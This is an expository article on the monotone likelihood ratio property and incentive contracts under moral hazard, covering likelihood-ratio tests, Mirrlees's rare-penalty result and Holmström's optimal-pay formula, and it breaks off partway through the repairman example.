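# The monotone likelihood ratio property and incentive pay under moral hazard

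## Hidden effort, likelihood ratios and cutoff tests

A family of probability distributions has the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) when a higher observation is always at least as strong a sign of a higher value of the underlying hidden quantity as a lower one is. Statisticians developed the condition in the 1950s for hypothesis testing. Economists took it up in the 1970s to study how to pay someone whose work cannot be observed.

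A factory owner can see how long a machine ran before it broke down, but not how carefully the repairman serviced it. The result depends on both effort and chance, and a contract can refer only to the result. Economists call this situation moral hazard. The principal is the party that pays, and the agent is the party that does the work and privately chooses how hard to do it. The result is called output, whether it is measured in money, sales or hours of running time.

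The monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) is the assumption that higher output is stronger evidence that the agent worked hard. This gives the principal a reason to pay more for higher output, but it does not guarantee that the best contract does so. That also depends on the agent's attitude to risk, how far pay can fall, and which other effort levels tempt the agent. A bonus for passing a cutoff is the best contract only under further conditions.

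### The model

Georgiadis (2022) sets out the order of play in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, a survey of the field. The principal offers a contract w, which pays w(x) for each possible output x. The agent accepts or takes its best alternative, whose value U₀ is its reservation utility. If the agent accepts, it chooses an effort level a at a private cost c(a). Output x is then drawn from a probability density f(x, a), and the principal pays w(x) and keeps the rest. Both sides know f, c, U₀ and the agent's utility function for money, u, and only a is hidden from the principal.

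The principal picks the contract, and the effort it hopes to bring about, so as to make the average of x − w(x) as large as possible. Two constraints bind it. The participation constraint is

∫ u(w(x)) f(x, a) dx − c(a) ≥ U₀,

so that the agent does at least as well as elsewhere. The incentive constraint is

∫ u(w(x)) f(x, a) dx − c(a) ≥ ∫ u(w(x)) f(x, a′) dx − c(a′) for every other effort a′,

so that the agent, left alone, prefers the effort that the principal has in mind.

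Without the incentive constraint, the solution is the first best, the outcome the principal could reach if it observed effort. If the agent is risk-averse and the principal is risk-neutral, the first-best contract is a flat wage, so the principal bears all the risk. But an agent on a flat wage whose effort is hidden will choose the least burdensome effort level. To induce more effort, the principal has to make pay depend on output, which exposes the agent to risk. The best contract under both constraints is the second best.

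Hidden effort does no damage in two special cases. First, if the principal and the agent are both risk-neutral, the principal can sell the agent the enterprise by paying w(x) = x − k, where k is a fixed fee. *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (Stole 1993) shows that the agent then chooses the first-best effort, because it keeps every extra unit of output. Second, effort may change which outputs are possible. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom 1979) gives an example in which output equals effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1. Output below the intended effort then proves that the agent fell short, so a harsh enough penalty for such outputs deters shirking and never falls on an agent who did the work. The standard model rules out this second case by assuming that every output is possible at every effort level, so output can provide evidence of shirking but cannot prove it.

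Earlier papers wrote output as a function x(a, θ) of effort and a random "state of nature" θ. Holmstrom followed James Mirrlees in dropping θ and treating effort as a choice among distributions of x. This gives the contract problem the form of a statistical inference problem, in which effort is the unknown parameter and output is the data.

With only two effort levels the link is easy to see. Write f_H and f_L for the densities under high and low effort, and c_H and c_L for the costs. The incentive constraint becomes

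∫ u(w(x)) [f_H(x) − f_L(x)] dx ≥ c_H − c_L.

Suppose the principal promises the agent one extra unit of utility if output is x. The promise raises the agent's expected utility by f_H(x) from working hard and by f_L(x) from shirking, so it adds f_H(x) − f_L(x) to the incentive to work. The incentive per unit of expected utility given to an agent who works hard is therefore 1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x), which depends on output only through the likelihood ratio f_H(x)/f_L(x). The promise has no effect on the incentive to work if x is equally likely under either effort level, and weakens it if x is more likely when the agent shirks.

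### The property and the score

The MLRP is a restriction on the shape of that ratio. For any two effort levels a′ > a, the ratio f(x, a′)/f(x, a) never falls as x rises. When output takes only separate values, probabilities replace densities and the definition is otherwise the same. A form without fractions is sometimes handier: for outputs x′ > x,

f(x′, a′) f(x, a) ≥ f(x, a′) f(x′, a).

If the inequality is always strict, the family has the strict MLRP. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the agent worked hard given output x are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Higher output therefore never lowers those odds, and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls it good news in this sense.

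The monotone likelihood ratio property depends on the values of the outputs only through their order. If three outputs worth 1, 2 and 3 were instead worth 1, 2 and 1,000, with the same probabilities, their likelihood ratios would not change. An output's value to the principal therefore does not determine how much it reveals about effort.

When effort varies continuously there is a second way to state the property. Let f_a be the derivative of the density with respect to effort. The score is s(x, a) = f_a(x, a)/f(x, a), which is the derivative of ln f(x, a) with respect to a. It measures how strongly an output speaks for slightly more effort against slightly less. Milgrom proved that a family has the MLRP exactly when its score never falls as output rises, at every effort level. The proof is short. Adding up the score over effort recovers the log of the likelihood ratio:

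ln [f(x, a′)/f(x, a)] = ∫ s(x, t) dt, with t running from a to a′.

If s(x, t) is nondecreasing in x for every t, so is its integral over t from a to a′, which equals ln [f(x, a′)/f(x, a)]. The likelihood ratio is therefore nondecreasing in x as well. Conversely, if the MLRP holds, then (1/h) ln [f(x, a + h)/f(x, a)] is nondecreasing in x for small h > 0. This expression tends to s(x, a) as h shrinks to zero, and a limit of nondecreasing functions is nondecreasing, so s(x, a) is too.

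The score also has mean zero, because total probability is one at every effort level and the changes f_a must sum to zero across outputs. So unless effort has no effect, some outputs are evidence of higher effort and others of lower effort.

Two families show what the score looks like in practice. If output is normal with mean a and variance σ², then ln f(x, a) is −(x − a)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and

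s(x, a) = (x − a)/σ².

When output x is normally distributed with mean equal to effort a and variance σ², the score is (x − a)/σ². It is linear in output and equals zero when output equals its expected value. Doubling the standard deviation cuts the weight on any surplus or shortfall to a quarter. The likelihood ratio of effort a′ to effort a is exp[(a′ − a)(x − (a + a′)/2)/σ²], which equals one when output is halfway between the two means.

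Holmstrom's repairman is the exponential case. The machine runs for a random time x with mean a, and f(x, a) = (1/a) e^(−x/a). Then ln f(x, a) = −ln a − x/a, and

s(x, a) = (x − a)/a².

This score is also a rising straight line, but it has a lower bound, which matters for punishment. Running time cannot go below zero, so the score cannot go below −1/a. An immediate breakdown, the worst possible outcome, is therefore only moderately strong evidence against the agent. The normal score has no lower bound, so a low enough outcome can be arbitrarily strong evidence against the agent.

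Milgrom's list of families with the property also includes the Poisson distribution and the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to θ. In the uniform case, the ratio never falls but has long flat stretches. It is constant up to the smaller θ and infinite from there to the larger one, so outputs within the same stretch give the same evidence about θ.

### Three outcomes

For example, suppose output is low, middling or high, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under low effort. The table compares these with two possible distributions under high effort, each named for the shape of its likelihood ratio.

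| | Low output | Middling output | High output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| High effort, rising example | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.40 | 1.17 | 2.25 |
| High effort, humped example | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.25 |

The rising example has the MLRP. Someone who initially thinks high and low effort are equally likely will put the probability of high effort at 29% after seeing low output, 54% after middling output and 69% after high output.

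In the humped example, high effort also raises the chance of at least middling output, from 0.5 to 0.7, and the chance of high output, from 0.2 to 0.25. But high output is weaker evidence of high effort than middling output is. An observer who again starts with a 50% belief in high effort moves to 60% after middling output and only 56% after high output, because high effort makes middling output 50% more likely and high output only 25% more likely. A principal who based pay only on evidence of effort would pay most for middling output.

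Stole gives a third pattern, the dipped example. The probabilities of low, middling and high output are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under low effort, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 under high effort. The ratios of the high-effort to the low-effort probabilities are therefore 0.8, 0.25 and 5. This could describe a risky project on which hard work usually leads to either great success or failure, while a mediocre result suggests low effort. High output is still the best evidence of high effort, but middling output is much worse evidence of it than low output.

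### Dominance and the hazard rate

The sense in which high effort helps in all three examples is first-order stochastic dominance: for every level of output, high effort gives at least as good a chance of exceeding it. The MLRP implies dominance, and the reason is that the ratio can cross one only once. Both densities integrate to one, so the likelihood ratio cannot stay below one everywhere, or above one everywhere. If it never falls, it starts at or below one, and after it has risen above one it stays there. Now let F(x, a) be the chance of output at or below x, and follow the gap

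D(x) = F(x, a) − F(x, a′), with a′ > a,

from the lowest output upwards. The gap starts at zero. It widens as long as the ratio is below one, since low outputs are then piling up faster under low effort. It narrows after that, and it ends at zero again, because both distributions have by then used up all their probability. So D(x) is never negative, and that is dominance.

Dominance implies that if pay never falls as output rises, the agent's expected utility from pay never falls as effort rises. Lovo (2021), in *Stochastic order and affiliation*, proves the general result in one line using integration by parts.

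The argument requires only that the likelihood ratio cross 1 once, which is a weaker condition than the MLRP. The humped example therefore also has dominance, since its ratios of 0.6, 1.5 and 1.25 cross 1 only once. Dominance concerns the whole upper tail of outputs, while the MLRP compares outputs one at a time.

Between the two lies the hazard-rate order. The hazard rate f(x, a)/(1 − F(x, a)) is the rate at which output stops at x, given that it has got as far as x. For the repairman's machine it is the breakdown rate among machines that have already run for x hours; in the exponential case it equals 1/a at every age. One distribution beats another in the hazard-rate order if its hazard rate is no higher anywhere. Lovo proves both links in the chain. For y > x the MLRP gives

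f(y, a′)/f(x, a′) ≥ f(y, a)/f(x, a).

Under the monotone likelihood ratio property, f(y, a′)/f(x, a′) ≥ f(y, a)/f(x, a) whenever y > x and a′ > a. Integrating over all y above x gives [1 − F(x, a′)]/f(x, a′) ≥ [1 − F(x, a)]/f(x, a). Taking reciprocals shows that the hazard rate, f/(1 − F), is no higher under the higher effort a′. The probability that the outcome exceeds x is exp(−the accumulated hazard up to x), so higher effort makes the outcome at least as likely to exceed every x.

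The three small examples show that neither implication holds in reverse. The hazard-rate order holds when the probability of producing at least a given output under high effort, divided by the same probability under low effort, rises with output. The table gives this ratio for low, middling and high output.

| Example | Likelihood ratios | Relative chance of reaching each output | MLRP | Hazard-rate order | Dominance |
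|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.40, 1.17, 2.25 | 1, 1.6, 2.25 | yes | yes | yes |
| Dipped | 0.80, 0.25, 5 | 1, 1.2, 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Humped | 0.60, 1.50, 1.25 | 1, 1.4, 1.25 | no | no | yes |

In the humped example, 64% of the projects that reach at least middling output stop there under high effort, compared with 60% under low effort. High effort therefore makes a project that has reached middling output slightly less likely to go on to the highest output.

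The hazard-rate order and dominance can hold without the full MLRP. *Stochastic Ordering under Weaker Likelihood-Ratio Shape Conditions* (Derbazi, 2026) proves that if the ratio of high-effort to low-effort likelihood falls and then rises, with a single turn, both hold when the ratio starts at or below one and both fail otherwise. The dipped example starts at 0.8, so both hold there. For a hump, the paper gives a different criterion that guarantees dominance. That criterion guarantees the hazard-rate order only if the ratio keeps rising once it has passed one, and the humped example violates this condition at its last step.

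These distinctions matter in contract theory because some results need only the weaker order. In *The form of incentive contracts* (2012), for instance, the hazard-rate order determines the shape of the contract when the agent is risk-neutral.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

The likelihood ratio entered statistics as the answer to a question about testing. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) looked for rules of behaviour that would not go wrong too often in the long run, having given up hope that a test could establish whether a particular hypothesis is true. Such a rule rejects a hypothesis when the data fall within a chosen region of possible observations. It can err by rejecting a true hypothesis or accepting a false one, which they compared with a court convicting the innocent or acquitting the guilty. They held that mathematics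 can control the two risks but that the investigator must decide how to balance them.

In a test for hidden effort, the null hypothesis is that the agent shirked, and rejecting it means concluding that the agent worked. In the terminology of Lehmann's *Testing Statistical Hypotheses* (1959), the size of the test, α, is the probability of reaching that conclusion when the agent shirked. Its power, β, is the probability of reaching it when the agent worked.

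By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful region of a given size contains the observations with the highest likelihood ratios. These are all the observations x at which f_H(x) ≥ k f_L(x), where the constant k is chosen to give the region that size.

Their proof compares the region, W, with any other region V of the same size. Since W and V are the same size, the parts left after removing their overlap have the same probability m under low effort. Everywhere in W, f_H ≥ k f_L, so the part left of W has probability at least km under high effort. Everywhere outside W, f_H < k f_L, so the part left of V has probability at most km under high effort. Adding the overlap back raises both probabilities equally, so W is at least as powerful as V.

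Lehmann makes this intuitive by imagining a shopper with a limited budget. Each output has a price, its probability under low effort, and a value, its probability under high effort. The shopper gets the most value by ranking the goods by value per unit of price and buying down the list until the budget runs out. In the rising example, high output ranks first, with a ratio of 2.25. A budget of α = 0.2 buys exactly the high output and gives a power of 0.45. A budget of 0.35 leaves another 0.15, which buys half of the middling output. The test then classes every agent with high output as high-effort and decides by coin toss for those with middling output, for a power of 0.45 + 0.175 = 0.625. Lehmann allows such randomisation because a test on discrete outcomes could otherwise have only a few exact sizes.

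In the humped example, middling output instead has the highest likelihood ratio, 1.5, and high output is second at 1.25. If the probability of false credit is capped at 0.3, the most powerful test credits only middling output, and its power is 0.45. A cutoff test has to credit high output first, which uses up 0.2 of the cap, and can then credit middling output only one time in three. Its power is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, five percentage points lower for the same probability of false credit.

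### From a cutoff on the ratio to a cutoff on output

The lemma always gives a cutoff on the likelihood ratio, and the MLRP turns it into a cutoff on output. If the ratio never falls as output rises, and output x has a ratio above k, then every larger output does too. The outputs that earn credit are therefore all those above some point x₀. *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (Shi, Wang and Ma, 2026) states that under the MLRP every region an optimal test could use is a half-line. The principal can then rank outputs by size without knowing their likelihoods.

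In their first worked example, Neyman and Pearson used n draws from a normal distribution with known standard deviation σ to test a mean of a₀ against a larger mean. Their test rejects a₀ when the sample mean is above a cutoff, which is a₀ + 1.645σ/√n for a test of size 5%. The cutoff doesn't depend on the larger mean, so the same test is best against every larger mean.

Neyman and Pearson also give an example with no such cutoff. If the mean is known and the hypotheses differ in the spread, the best evidence for a larger spread is an observation far from the mean on either side. If an agent's effort made output more variable without raising its average, the evidence of effort would be in both tails, and a cutoff on output would be the wrong test. In this case the MLRP holds for output's squared distance from the mean but not for output itself. Using the wrong summary of the data makes the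 test less powerful. With five observations and a size of 1%, Neyman and Pearson found that their best test misses a doubling of the standard deviation 42% of the time, while a test based on the sample variance, which ignores the known mean, misses it 49% of the time.

Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, generalized the normal example, and their result on testing is now called the Karlin–Rubin theorem. If a family has the MLRP and we test the hypothesis that the parameter is at most a₀ against the alternative that it is larger, the rule "reject if x > x₀" is uniformly most powerful, meaning that no other test of the same size has more power against any alternative.

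For the proof, let x₀ be the output level that is exceeded with probability exactly α at a₀. Fix any alternative a₁ > a₀, and let k be the likelihood ratio at x₀. By the MLRP, the ratio is at least k at every output above x₀ and at most k at every output below it, so by the lemma the cutoff rule is the most powerful test of a₀ against a₁. The choice of x₀ does not depend on a₁, so the same rule is most powerful against every alternative above a₀. The hypothesis also includes parameters below a₀. By dominance, the probability of exceeding x₀ is no higher there than at a₀, so the probability of crediting a shirker never exceeds α. If x₀ itself has positive probability, the test may need to randomise at that point.

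Their paper also showed that, with the MLRP and losses of a suitable form, a statistician choosing among any finite number of actions, not just two verdicts, need only consider rules that pick higher actions for higher observations. Athey and Levin (1997), in *The Value of Information in Monotone Decision Problems*, credit them with the first analysis of such problems, which have since spread through economics.

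The property also helps when the principal has to learn the distributions from records. Shi and colleagues found that, without restrictions on the distributions, finite samples cannot reveal how well two unknown distributions can be told apart. However large the samples, the worst-case rates of the two kinds of error add up to at least one, which is no better than a test that ignores the data. With the MLRP, it is enough to try every cutoff and compare the observed frequencies on either side of it. This works because the observed frequencies above all cutoffs approach their true probabilities together as the sample grows. With 1,000 observations from a distribution, all of them are within about 4.3 percentage points of the true probabilities with 95% confidence. If the MLRP turns out to be false, the procedure's false alarm rate still stays within its stated limit, though it may miss real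 differences.

Recent contract theory uses the lemma directly. In *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026), where output comes from a system that evolves over time, the best contract bases its reward on a likelihood-ratio test of high effort against low. *Midterm Review* (2026) describes a contract with capped pay as a randomised test of shirking against work, and separates the test's likelihood-ratio form from its cutoff in the signal. The likelihood-ratio form holds for general noise, provided the cap is high enough to motivate effort. The cutoff came from assuming normally distributed noise.

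A contract still differs from a test, because the principal in the model knows the agent's tastes and wrote the contract, so it can work out which effort the agent will choose and learns nothing new from output. Holmstrom conceded in a footnote that reading the score as an inference about effort is therefore not quite accurate, though he thought it matched the way people reason in practice. Georgiadis explains that pay has to follow the evidence anyway because the agent must face the rewards and penalties before it chooses its effort. Stole points out that once the agent has done the work, but before the output is known, both sides would usually gain by replacing the contract with a safer one, since the risk can no longer affect effort. If the agent expects that to happen, the incentive disappears, so the principal has to be able to commit to a contract that it will later wish to change.

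## Mirrlees and the rare heavy penalty, 1974 to 1975

A principal that can commit to a contract in advance can threaten a penalty so severe that the principal almost never has to impose it. In 1974 the British economist James Mirrlees showed that, when output is normally distributed, such threats can bring the principal as close as it likes to the first best. He finished a fuller treatment in 1975, later published as *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999).

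### A contract that jumps

The result depends on Mirrlees's decision to treat output as a distribution that effort shifts. Papers that kept the state of nature θ, with output x(a, θ), described the agent's best effort by the condition

E[u′(w(x)) w′(x) x_a(a, θ)] = c′(a).

This contains w′, the slope of a contract that the principal has yet to find, so these papers had to assume that the best contract has a slope everywhere. In Mirrlees's version the agent's condition is

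∫ u(w(x)) f_a(x, a) dx = c′(a),

and only the density has to be smooth. A contract that jumps at a cutoff is then as easy to handle as any other.

When output is effort plus a uniform random amount between 0 and 1, pay under the best contract may well jump. Holmstrom credits the idea to a 1976 paper by Frøystein Gjesdal. The principal wants effort a*, so it pays the first-best wage if output is at least a* and otherwise reduces the agent's utility by P. An agent whose effort is below a* by d, where d is less than 1, produces less than a* with probability d and so loses Pd in utility on average.

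Let m = c′(a*) be the cost of the last unit of effort. If each unit of effort costs more than the one before, falling short by d saves the agent at most md, so a penalty of P = m deters every shortfall up to 1. A larger shortfall is certain to bring the penalty, so P only has to exceed the total effort cost the agent could save. The penalty can therefore be modest. The agent bears no risk, and the principal gets exactly the first best.

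No smooth contract does as well here. According to Holmstrom, two earlier papers, one by Spence and Zeckhauser and one by Harris and Raviv, got similar examples wrong because they assumed smoothness. Harris and Raviv had also studied monitors that detect any shirking with positive probability, which Holmstrom dismissed as almost equivalent to watching the agent directly.

### Normal output

With normal noise, no outcome is proof. Suppose output is effort plus a normal error with standard deviation 1. Any output can follow any effort, and a diligent agent will sometimes fall below any cutoff. The principal sets the cutoff k standard deviations below the intended effort a*, pays a flat wage above it and takes utility P away below it. Write φ for the standard normal density and Φ for the standard normal distribution function. At a*, a little more effort reduces the expected penalty at the rate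 Pφ(k). For the agent to stop at a*, this has to equal the marginal cost of effort m, so

P = m/φ(k).

A diligent agent suffers the penalty with probability Φ(−k), and its expected loss is

PΦ(−k) = mΦ(−k)/φ(k).

| Cutoff below the mean | Chance of penalty at intended effort | Chance if effort is one unit lower | Penalty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 1 in 44 | 1 in 6 | 18.5m | 0.42m |
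| 3 standard deviations | 1 in 741 | 1 in 44 | 226m | 0.30m |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 32,000 | 673,000m | 0.19m |

As the cutoff moves down, the penalty grows rapidly but the expected loss shrinks. An agent who reduces effort by one unit becomes about 7 times as likely to be penalized at the first cutoff, 17 times at the second and 110 times at the third, so the penalty falls increasingly selectively on shirkers.

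A general formula explains why. For any distribution and any cutoff z, the incentive from the penalty is −P F_a(z, a) and the expected loss is P F(z, a). Since F_a is the score added up over all outputs below the cutoff, weighted by their density, F_a/F is the average score of the penalised outputs. It follows that

expected loss = m ÷ (size of the average score below the cutoff).

With normal output and a standard deviation of 1, the score is x − a, and its average below the three cutoffs is −2.4, −3.3 and −5.2. Stole uses the MLRP to bound the loss. Every output below the cutoff has a score of −k or lower, so the expected loss is at most m/k, which goes to zero as k grows. A standard deviation of σ multiplies the loss by σ, but the loss still goes to zero, so the principal can approach the first best however noisy output is.

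These calculations show only that the agent cannot gain from small changes in effort, and Mirrlees warned in the 1975 paper that this is not always enough. Here it is enough if the penalty is large. Above the cutoff, the gain from working a little harder shrinks as effort rises while the cost of doing so grows, so a* is the agent's best choice in that range. Below the cutoff, the agent suffers the penalty more than half the time, and a large enough penalty makes the expected loss greater than anything the agent could save by idling.

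The principal must raise the flat wage to make up for the expected loss, or the agent will not sign. As the loss vanishes, this higher wage falls towards the first-best wage. Expected pay lies between the two, so it also converges to the first-best wage. It never reaches that wage, because a contract that costs exactly that much would have to be flat, and flat pay gives no incentive. There is always a better contract with a lower cutoff and a heavier penalty, so the principal's problem has no solution.

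### How severe the penalties have to be

The scheme needs a score with no lower bound and an agent who can lose any amount of utility. If the agent could lose at most 100m, the cutoff could be no more than 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, and a cutoff scheme could not bring the expected loss below 0.33m. The abstract printed with Mirrlees's 1999 paper puzzlingly gives the condition on utility as "a model with bounded agent's utility". Later accounts give the opposite condition. Holmström (2016), in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, requires utility that is "unbounded below", and Stole requires unlimited punishments. Kadan, Reny and Swinkels (2009), in *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that a lower bound on utility rules the example out. Mirrlees may have meant bounded above, though this is a guess. The utility function −1/w,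 for instance, stays below zero however much the agent earns and falls without limit as pay approaches zero.

If the agent's utility is the logarithm of pay, pay can never be negative, but utility has no lower bound. With this utility and m = 0.1, the agent needs roughly 10% more pay to be willing to raise average output by one standard deviation. At k = 2 the penalty divides the agent's pay by about 6. At k = 3 it divides pay by about 6 billion, which turns a salary of $100,000 into a tiny fraction of a cent. At k = 5 the divisor has more than 29,000 digits.

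In this example, the rare penalty costs the principal more than a smooth contract with the same marginal incentive until the penalties are extreme, with a cutoff about 20 standard deviations below the mean. Under the smooth contract, the logarithm of pay rises by 0.1 for each extra unit of output, and expected pay is only 0.5% above the first-best wage. Under the rare penalty, the excess is 2.3% at k = 2, 3.0% at k = 3 and 1.9% at k = 5. It rises from k = 2 to k = 3 because at k = 2 the principal withholds most of the pay of the one diligent agent in 44 whom it penalises, while at k = 3 it penalises almost nobody.

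With stronger incentives (m = 1), the smooth contract costs 65% more than the first best, while the cutoff contract costs 49% more at k = 2 and 21% more at k = 5. The cutoff contract therefore has its greatest advantage when the agent strongly dislikes effort, but even at k = 2 its penalty then cuts pay by a factor of about 100 million.

### Distributions that escape the result

Under the MLRP, the lowest outputs are the strongest evidence of shirking, so the penalty belongs below a cutoff. Without the property, the principal could penalise the outputs with the lowest scores, wherever they lie. But the MLRP does not determine how strong the evidence gets. If the score never falls below −B, each unit of expected loss provides at most B units of incentive, so a contract that uses only penalties must impose an expected loss of at least m/B to provide the required incentive m.

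In Holmstrom's repairman example, the score cannot go below −1/a, where a is the machine's average running time, so the expected loss is at least ma. A penalty for breakdowns in the first few seconds brings the loss close to ma, and making the penalty heavier and rarer barely reduces the loss further. Holmstrom called the example exceptional because he could solve it without limiting pay. With Poisson output, the score cannot go below −1, so the expected loss is at least m.

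Mirrlees's scheme can fail even when output has no lower limit. Suppose the noise follows the Laplace distribution, so that the density of output is ½e^(−|x − a|). This family has the MLRP, but the score is −1 everywhere below the mean. An output far below the mean is therefore no stronger evidence of shirking than one slightly below it, and every cutoff below the mean gives an expected loss of exactly m. The scheme can also work when output has a lower limit. If the logarithm of output is normal with mean a and standard deviation 1, output is always positive, but the score ln x − a falls without limit as output approaches zero.

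The principal also cannot approach the first best if there are only finitely many outputs and each has a positive probability at every effort level. In the rising example of the previous section, low output has probability 0.5 under low effort and 0.2 under high effort. To deter shirking by penalising low output, the principal must set the penalty at 3.3 times the extra cost of high effort. The agent's expected loss is then two-thirds of that extra cost, and no other pattern of penalties deters shirking with a smaller expected loss.

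Very high output can be overwhelming evidence of hard work even when low output is not overwhelming evidence of shirking, as with the repairman's machine. But a rare giant prize is a poor substitute for a rare giant penalty, because a risk-averse agent values each extra dollar less than the one before. If utility is the square root of pay, doubling the agent's utility requires quadrupling the pay. With a penalty, each further dollar withheld removes more utility than the one before.

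### The objections and the bound on pay

Holmström called the example extremely unrealistic, but he thought effort plus normal noise was too natural a model to set aside. The obvious objection is that people have limited wealth and courts do not enforce ruinous contracts. In 1979 he restricted pay to an interval, because the agent's wealth sets a floor and the principal's wealth plus output sets a ceiling. Later models of limited liability set the floor at zero or another fixed amount. A floor rules out ever heavier penalties as long as the agent's utility at the floor is finite. With logarithmic utility the floor must be positive, because utility falls without bound as pay approaches zero.

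Bounds on pay did not guarantee that a best contract exists. A contract could alternate between two payments over ever narrower bands of output, and a sequence of such contracts need not converge to any ordinary contract. Holmstrom therefore also limited the total amount by which pay could swing up and down. Kadan and colleagues object that this restriction is arbitrary, since a contract outside it might be better. They let the principal pay by lottery, so that the alternating contracts converge to a random choice between the two payments. They prove that a best contract exists, without assuming the MLRP, if the agent's utility and the principal's losses are both bounded below, and if the principal's losses grow disproportionately as the agent's utility increases without limit. Their theorem also needs some technical conditions on continuity and on the signals, but it does not need an upper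 limit on pay, for which they saw less justification.

Hart and Holmstrom, in *The theory of contracts*, thought that repairs such as bounding the agent's utility or the likelihood ratio missed the main problem, which is that the scheme works only if the principal knows the agent's tastes and the distribution of output exactly. In the normal example, a principal who believes that the standard deviation is 1 might set the cutoff at 5 and the penalty at 673,000m. If the true standard deviation is 1.1, a diligent agent suffers the penalty nearly ten times as often as planned. Its expected loss is 1.84m instead of 0.19m, so it would refuse the contract, and the incentive to work is eight times as strong as needed. If the true standard deviation is 0.9, the incentive is only 6% of what the principal needs, and the agent slacks.

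The principal could not easily detect such an error from past records either, since a diligent agent's output falls below the cutoff only once in 3.5 million periods. It would have to infer the shape of the far tail from ordinary outcomes, but normal and Laplace noise look similar near the middle and have opposite implications in the tail. A floor on pay limits the damage from a mistake because it keeps the cutoff where outcomes are common enough for the principal to count. With a maximum penalty of 10m, for example, the cutoff can be at most 1.7 standard deviations below the mean. A diligent agent then falls below it about once in 21 periods and has an expected loss of 0.48m.

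## Holmström and Milgrom: pay follows the evidence of effort, 1979 to 1981

Once a floor on pay rules out ever rarer and heavier penalties, the principal must decide what to pay at ordinary outputs as well as very low ones. Holmström gave the standard answer in 1979, a formula that ties pay at each output to that output's score. Two years later, Milgrom used the MLRP to conclude that pay rises with output.

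### The first-order approach and the formula

The principal can work in two steps: find the cheapest contract that induces a given effort a, then compare the profit from different efforts. The hard part is the incentive constraint. When effort varies continuously, it contains a separate inequality for every other effort the agent might choose. Holmstrom replaced them all with Mirrlees's condition that a small change in effort does not help the agent:

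∫ u(w(x)) f_a(x, a) dx = c′(a).

Economists call this replacement the first-order approach. The equation holds at every peak and trough of the agent's expected utility, so a contract can satisfy it even when the agent prefers a different effort. Stole therefore describes solving the problem with the equation and then checking whether the solution satisfies the original constraint. Holmstrom assumed that the agent has a single best effort under the optimal contract, and admitted that he could not justify this assumption in general.

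To find the cheapest contract, attach a multiplier λ to the participation constraint and a multiplier μ to the equation above. Each multiplier measures how much the principal would gain if its constraint eased by one unit. Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, simplifies the algebra by letting the principal choose the agent's utility at each output, v(x) = u(w(x)), instead of the wage. Both constraints are then linear in v. If h(v) is the wage that gives the agent utility v, the principal maximises

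∫ [x − h(v(x))] f dx + λ[∫ v(x) f dx − c(a) − U₀] + μ[∫ v(x) f_a dx − c′(a)].

No term links the utility at one output to the utility at another, so the principal can choose v(x) separately at each x. Setting the derivative with respect to v(x) to zero gives −h′(v) f + λf + μf_a = 0. An extra unit of utility costs 1/u′(w) in money, so h′ = 1/u′. Dividing by f gives the formula:

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ f_a(x, a)/f(x, a).

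Mirrlees had derived a version of this formula in 1974. Holmström put bounds on pay, so the formula applies wherever its solution lies within them, and elsewhere pay equals the minimum or maximum.

The left side is the cost of giving the agent one more unit of utility at output x. Because the score has mean zero, λ is the average of that cost over all outputs. If μ were zero, pay would be the same at every output. The term μ f_a/f measures how far the principal departs from this flat wage to create an incentive.

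Holmström interpreted the ratio f_a/f as benefit over cost, as in the two-effort calculation of the first section. Here f_a determines how much extra utility at output x strengthens the incentive, and f determines how much insurance is lost. Even if an output's probability responds strongly to effort, a large bonus for that output is a poor choice if the output is also very common, because the principal would pay the bonus too often.

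In the normal model, which has no best contract, the formula cannot hold at low enough outputs, because the score makes the right side negative while 1/u′ is always positive.

### Why μ is positive

Pay rises with the score only if μ is positive. With a negative μ, the principal would pay most for the outputs that are the best evidence of shirking. Georgiadis, in *Module 5*, gives a short proof that this cannot happen when the principal is risk-neutral. Suppose μ ≤ 0, and let ŵ be the flat wage at which 1/u′(ŵ) = λ. By the formula, pay is at most ŵ wherever the score is positive and at least ŵ wherever it is negative. Therefore

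∫ u(w(x)) f_a dx ≤ u(ŵ) ∫ f_a dx = 0.

But the left side must equal c′(a), which is positive, so μ is positive. Georgiadis assumes the MLRP when he states the result, although the argument works without it.

Holmström's own proof also covers a risk-averse principal, who wants pay to rise with output anyway so that the agent shares the risk. The agent then has some incentive even when μ is zero, and the short proof fails. Holmström instead showed that if μ were zero or negative, the principal would gain by asking for slightly more effort, so the effort it had chosen could not have been the best. This step needs first-order stochastic dominance. A positive μ thus means that the principal would still like the agent to work harder under the second-best contract.

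### The repairman's contract

Holmstrom worked out one contract in full, for the repairman whose machine runs for an exponentially distributed time x with mean a. Each unit of time is worth one unit of money to a risk-neutral principal. The repairman's utility from money is 2√w and the cost of effort is a². Since 1/u′(w) = √w and the score is (x − a)/a², the formula becomes

√w(x) = λ + μ(x − a)/a².

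The left side of the incentive equation is 2μ times the variance of the score, or 2μ/a², because f_a is the score times f and the score has mean zero. The right side is 2a, so μ = a³ and √w(x) = λ − a² + ax.

For the choice of effort, Holmstrom held λ fixed and maximised the principal's expected profit plus λ times the agent's expected utility. Expected pay is λ² + a⁴, in which a⁴ is the extra pay that compensates the agent for bearing risk. The agent's expected utility from pay is 2λ. The objective is therefore

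a − λ² − a⁴ + λ(2λ − a²),

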